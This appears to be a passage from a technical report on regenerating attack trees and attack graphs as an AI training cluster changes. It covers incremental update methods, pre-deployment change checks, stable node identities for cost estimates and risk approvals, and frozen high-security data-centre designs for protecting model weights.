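Saha (2008), in *Extending Logical Attack Graphs for Efficient Vulnerability Analysis*, added incremental updating to MulVAL's approach and tested it on simulated networks. For one experiment, Saha added a host to networks of 200, or removed one, and compared the time with that of a complete recalculation:

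| Network layout | Adding a host | Removing a host |
|---|---|---|
| Every host connects to every other | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| Fully connected groups, with a single link between groups | 23.6% | 0.7% |
| Ring | 40.0% | 0.1% |
| Star | 60.0% | 0.1% |
| Tree | 60.3% | 0.1% |

When a host was added, updating the existing analysis saved the most time on the fully connected network, which also takes longest to analyse from scratch. Adding or removing up to 100 individual connections gave similar results. Saha's program handles removals quickly because it stores which facts support which and only has to follow those records. For additions, it has to match rules against facts again.

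*A Differential Datalog Interpreter* (2023) reports the opposite, that deletion is often much slower than addition in practice. This is probably because the usual form of delete and rederive runs the rules backwards to look for other support. Hu and colleagues show how slow this can be with an abstract example, which has a close equivalent in security. Suppose a rule links any two accounts on the same machine, and each of 1,000 machines has the shared administrator account and one service account of its own. Deriving all the links takes a few thousand look-ups. If the company deletes the service accounts, the program has to check whether each one still shares a machine with the administrator account. It may go through all 1,000 machines for each service account, a total of a million look-ups.

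This matters for training clusters because a single job can occupy thousands of machines and release them all at once. A generator for such a cluster should either store the support for each fact, as Saha's does, or rebuild its output from scratch when a large part of the system disappears.

Saha's method also covers rules that contain "not". With these rules, an addition can remove an attack. For example, if a rule gives a role access unless a policy denies it, adding a denial removes that access and everything that depended on it.

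Other researchers update graphs in simpler ways. *Efficient Update on Exploitation Graphs for Vulnerability Analysis* presents an algorithm that inserts new exploits into an existing graph with much less computation than regenerating it. *Threat Modelling in Internet of Things (IoT) Environment Using Dynamic Attack Graphs* (2023) describes what happens when a clinic's network merges with a patient's. Its program reruns the same database query, but reuses existing nodes and creates only the missing ones.

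All three methods update a graph, which a program must then turn into a tree. If the program factors out common steps, one new attack can rearrange branches unrelated to the change.

### Testing a change before deployment

Saha's main purpose was to let administrators test changes before making them on the real network. They can delete facts from the displayed graph and see the effect. The program also computes the difference between the old and new graphs.

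The same idea suits infrastructure as code, because the proposed change is already in a file:

1. An engineer proposes a change, and the deployment tool prints a plan of what it would create, alter or delete.
2. The generator makes the corresponding changes to a copy of the system model.
3. It compares the minimal attacks before and after.
4. The person reviewing the code sees any new attack next to the lines that cause it.

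For the evaluation role, the first proposal would produce no new minimal attack, while the second would produce the message "new attack on the weights: take over an evaluation server". A check that compares each resource with a fixed rule, such as "no store is open to the public", would pass both proposals, because the evaluation role is a legitimate internal role.

Saha measured how quickly the updates run, but not how many dangerous changes administrators catch with them. This kind of check also misses changes that engineers make by hand, so the generator must also process notifications from the live system. By the time it finds an attack this way, the attack is already possible.

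Blocking every change that adds an attack would probably lead engineers to work around the check. The company could instead block only changes that make the cheapest attack cheaper. Steps b and c together cost the attacker $4,000, so if step d costs $3,000, the second proposal would need special approval. If d costs $4,500, the proposal would go through. The reviewer should still see the new attack, because it would become the cheapest one if the company later secured the scheduling server.

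### Regenerating trees inside a running system

SAFT-GT is part of the loop that controls the system, so it can assess risk during operation and not only before deployment. One component monitors the drone, SAFT-GT calculates the risk of each hazard, and a planning component can use the results to decide whether to change the configuration. Fourteen minutes is a long time for a drone in flight, so the planner would have to rely on earlier results for the slow steps. Pekaric and colleagues did not time the reconfiguration.

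They also presented the approach to seven researchers with experience in safety engineering. Six considered it relevant or very relevant, but only one rated it applicable overall; the other six were neutral. One participant asked why the analysis should not happen at design time. Another answered that nobody can foresee every state of such a system, and that engineers may add new components later.

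Participants also warned that attackers could target the mechanism that reconfigures the system. Similarly, an attacker who can suppress or alter a training cluster's messages about new jobs and permissions can keep an attack out of the tree, so the model should include the system that collects this information.

SAFT-GT considers attacks on confidentiality only when they can also make the system fail. To cover the theft of model weights, an analyst would have to define that theft as a failure and draw a fault tree for it.

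The published tests discussed so far cover office networks, factories, vehicles, buildings and cloud applications, but not a cluster that trains large AI models. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) comes closest, since it applies MulVAL's attack graphs to machine-learning systems in production. A developer could test a generator by replaying several weeks of real changes to a cluster, including some known mistakes, and recording how long each mistake takes to appear in the tree and what share of all the changes affect it.

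### Keeping estimates and approvals

Regenerating a tree can lose work that people have added to it, such as analysts' cost estimates for leaves and managers' approvals of the remaining risk. If the generator renumbers the nodes on every run, nothing links this work to the new tree. Matching old nodes to new ones by position fails when branches move, and matching by label fails when someone renames a component or a language model words the same step differently.

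Deriving each node's identity from the system model is more reliable. A goal can take its identity from the fact it stands for, such as "the attacker has role T", and a step from its rule and the exact facts that the rule used. The identity then stays the same in every run and for every copy of the node, so an analyst has to enter each estimate only once.

Two methods described earlier contain parts of this solution. The fragment-based method of Pekaric and colleagues gives each attack step a name that other trees can use to refer to it, such as a vulnerability's public number. In a cluster, the name should also identify the machine, because exploiting a flaw on an isolated test server may take far more effort than exploiting it on a server that faces the internet.

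Paul links tree nodes to elements of the architecture model. If an engineer deletes an element, the tool can attach a warning to the affected subtree so that an expert reviews the subtree before it disappears. Paul intended this for large new systems rather than changes to existing ones, mainly because the designers of a new system start from scratch. Paul also says that the contracts for building a system and assessing its risks usually end at delivery. A training cluster, however, keeps changing long after delivery.

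A note can go out of date even if its step keeps the same identity. If the company shortens the life of its credentials, "steal a credential" is still the same step, but the $5,000 estimate may be too low. Each estimate should therefore list the facts behind it, and the tool should prompt for a new estimate when any of them changes.

An approval applies to a set of attacks, so the tool can store the minimal attacks that the manager saw and compare them with the current ones. Suppose a manager accepted the risk from {a} and {b, c} in the original weights example:

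| Change | Difference between the trees | Difference between the minimal attacks | Does the approval still apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E can read the files | A branch with E and d appears under "read the files" | None | Yes |
| E can also decrypt them | The same branch appears under "decrypt the files" | {d} is new | No, someone has to review {d} |
| Step a no longer gives T | Step a disappears from both copies of T | {a} has gone | Yes, if the manager has accepted {d} |

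Comparing the trees node by node would raise an alarm after all three changes and whenever factoring rearranged the branches. Comparing minimal attacks raises an alarm only when there is a new attack. This comparison becomes impractical when there are millions of minimal attacks, and the tool then has to compare the underlying graphs, in which each fact appears only once.

Showing reviewers only the differences also saves them reading. *Forecasting Attacker Actions using Alert-driven Attack Graphs* (2024) describes a program that regenerates attack graphs every hour from intrusion alerts. In one dataset, 24 graphs averaging 6.6 nodes grew within ten hours to 76 graphs averaging 17.6, a more than eightfold increase in total nodes. These graphs show attacks in progress rather than every possible attack, but a reviewer who received the full set each hour would likewise have too much to read.

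### Allowing fewer changes

If people cannot review changes as fast as engineers make them, another option is to make fewer changes. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes sites with fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access to protect trained models from the most capable state attackers. An attack tree for such a site would rarely go out of date.

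RAND acknowledges that these constraints limit general use, and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design would be hard to apply to training, where engineers keep adjusting the code. Wan and colleagues recorded 28 runs in ten days for a single job on 1,000 GPUs, partly because of such adjustments. A developer could instead freeze only the roles, keys and connections around the weights, and let the training code change. Code changes could still introduce flaws that allow new attacks, but a new permission like the evaluation role's would need a review first.
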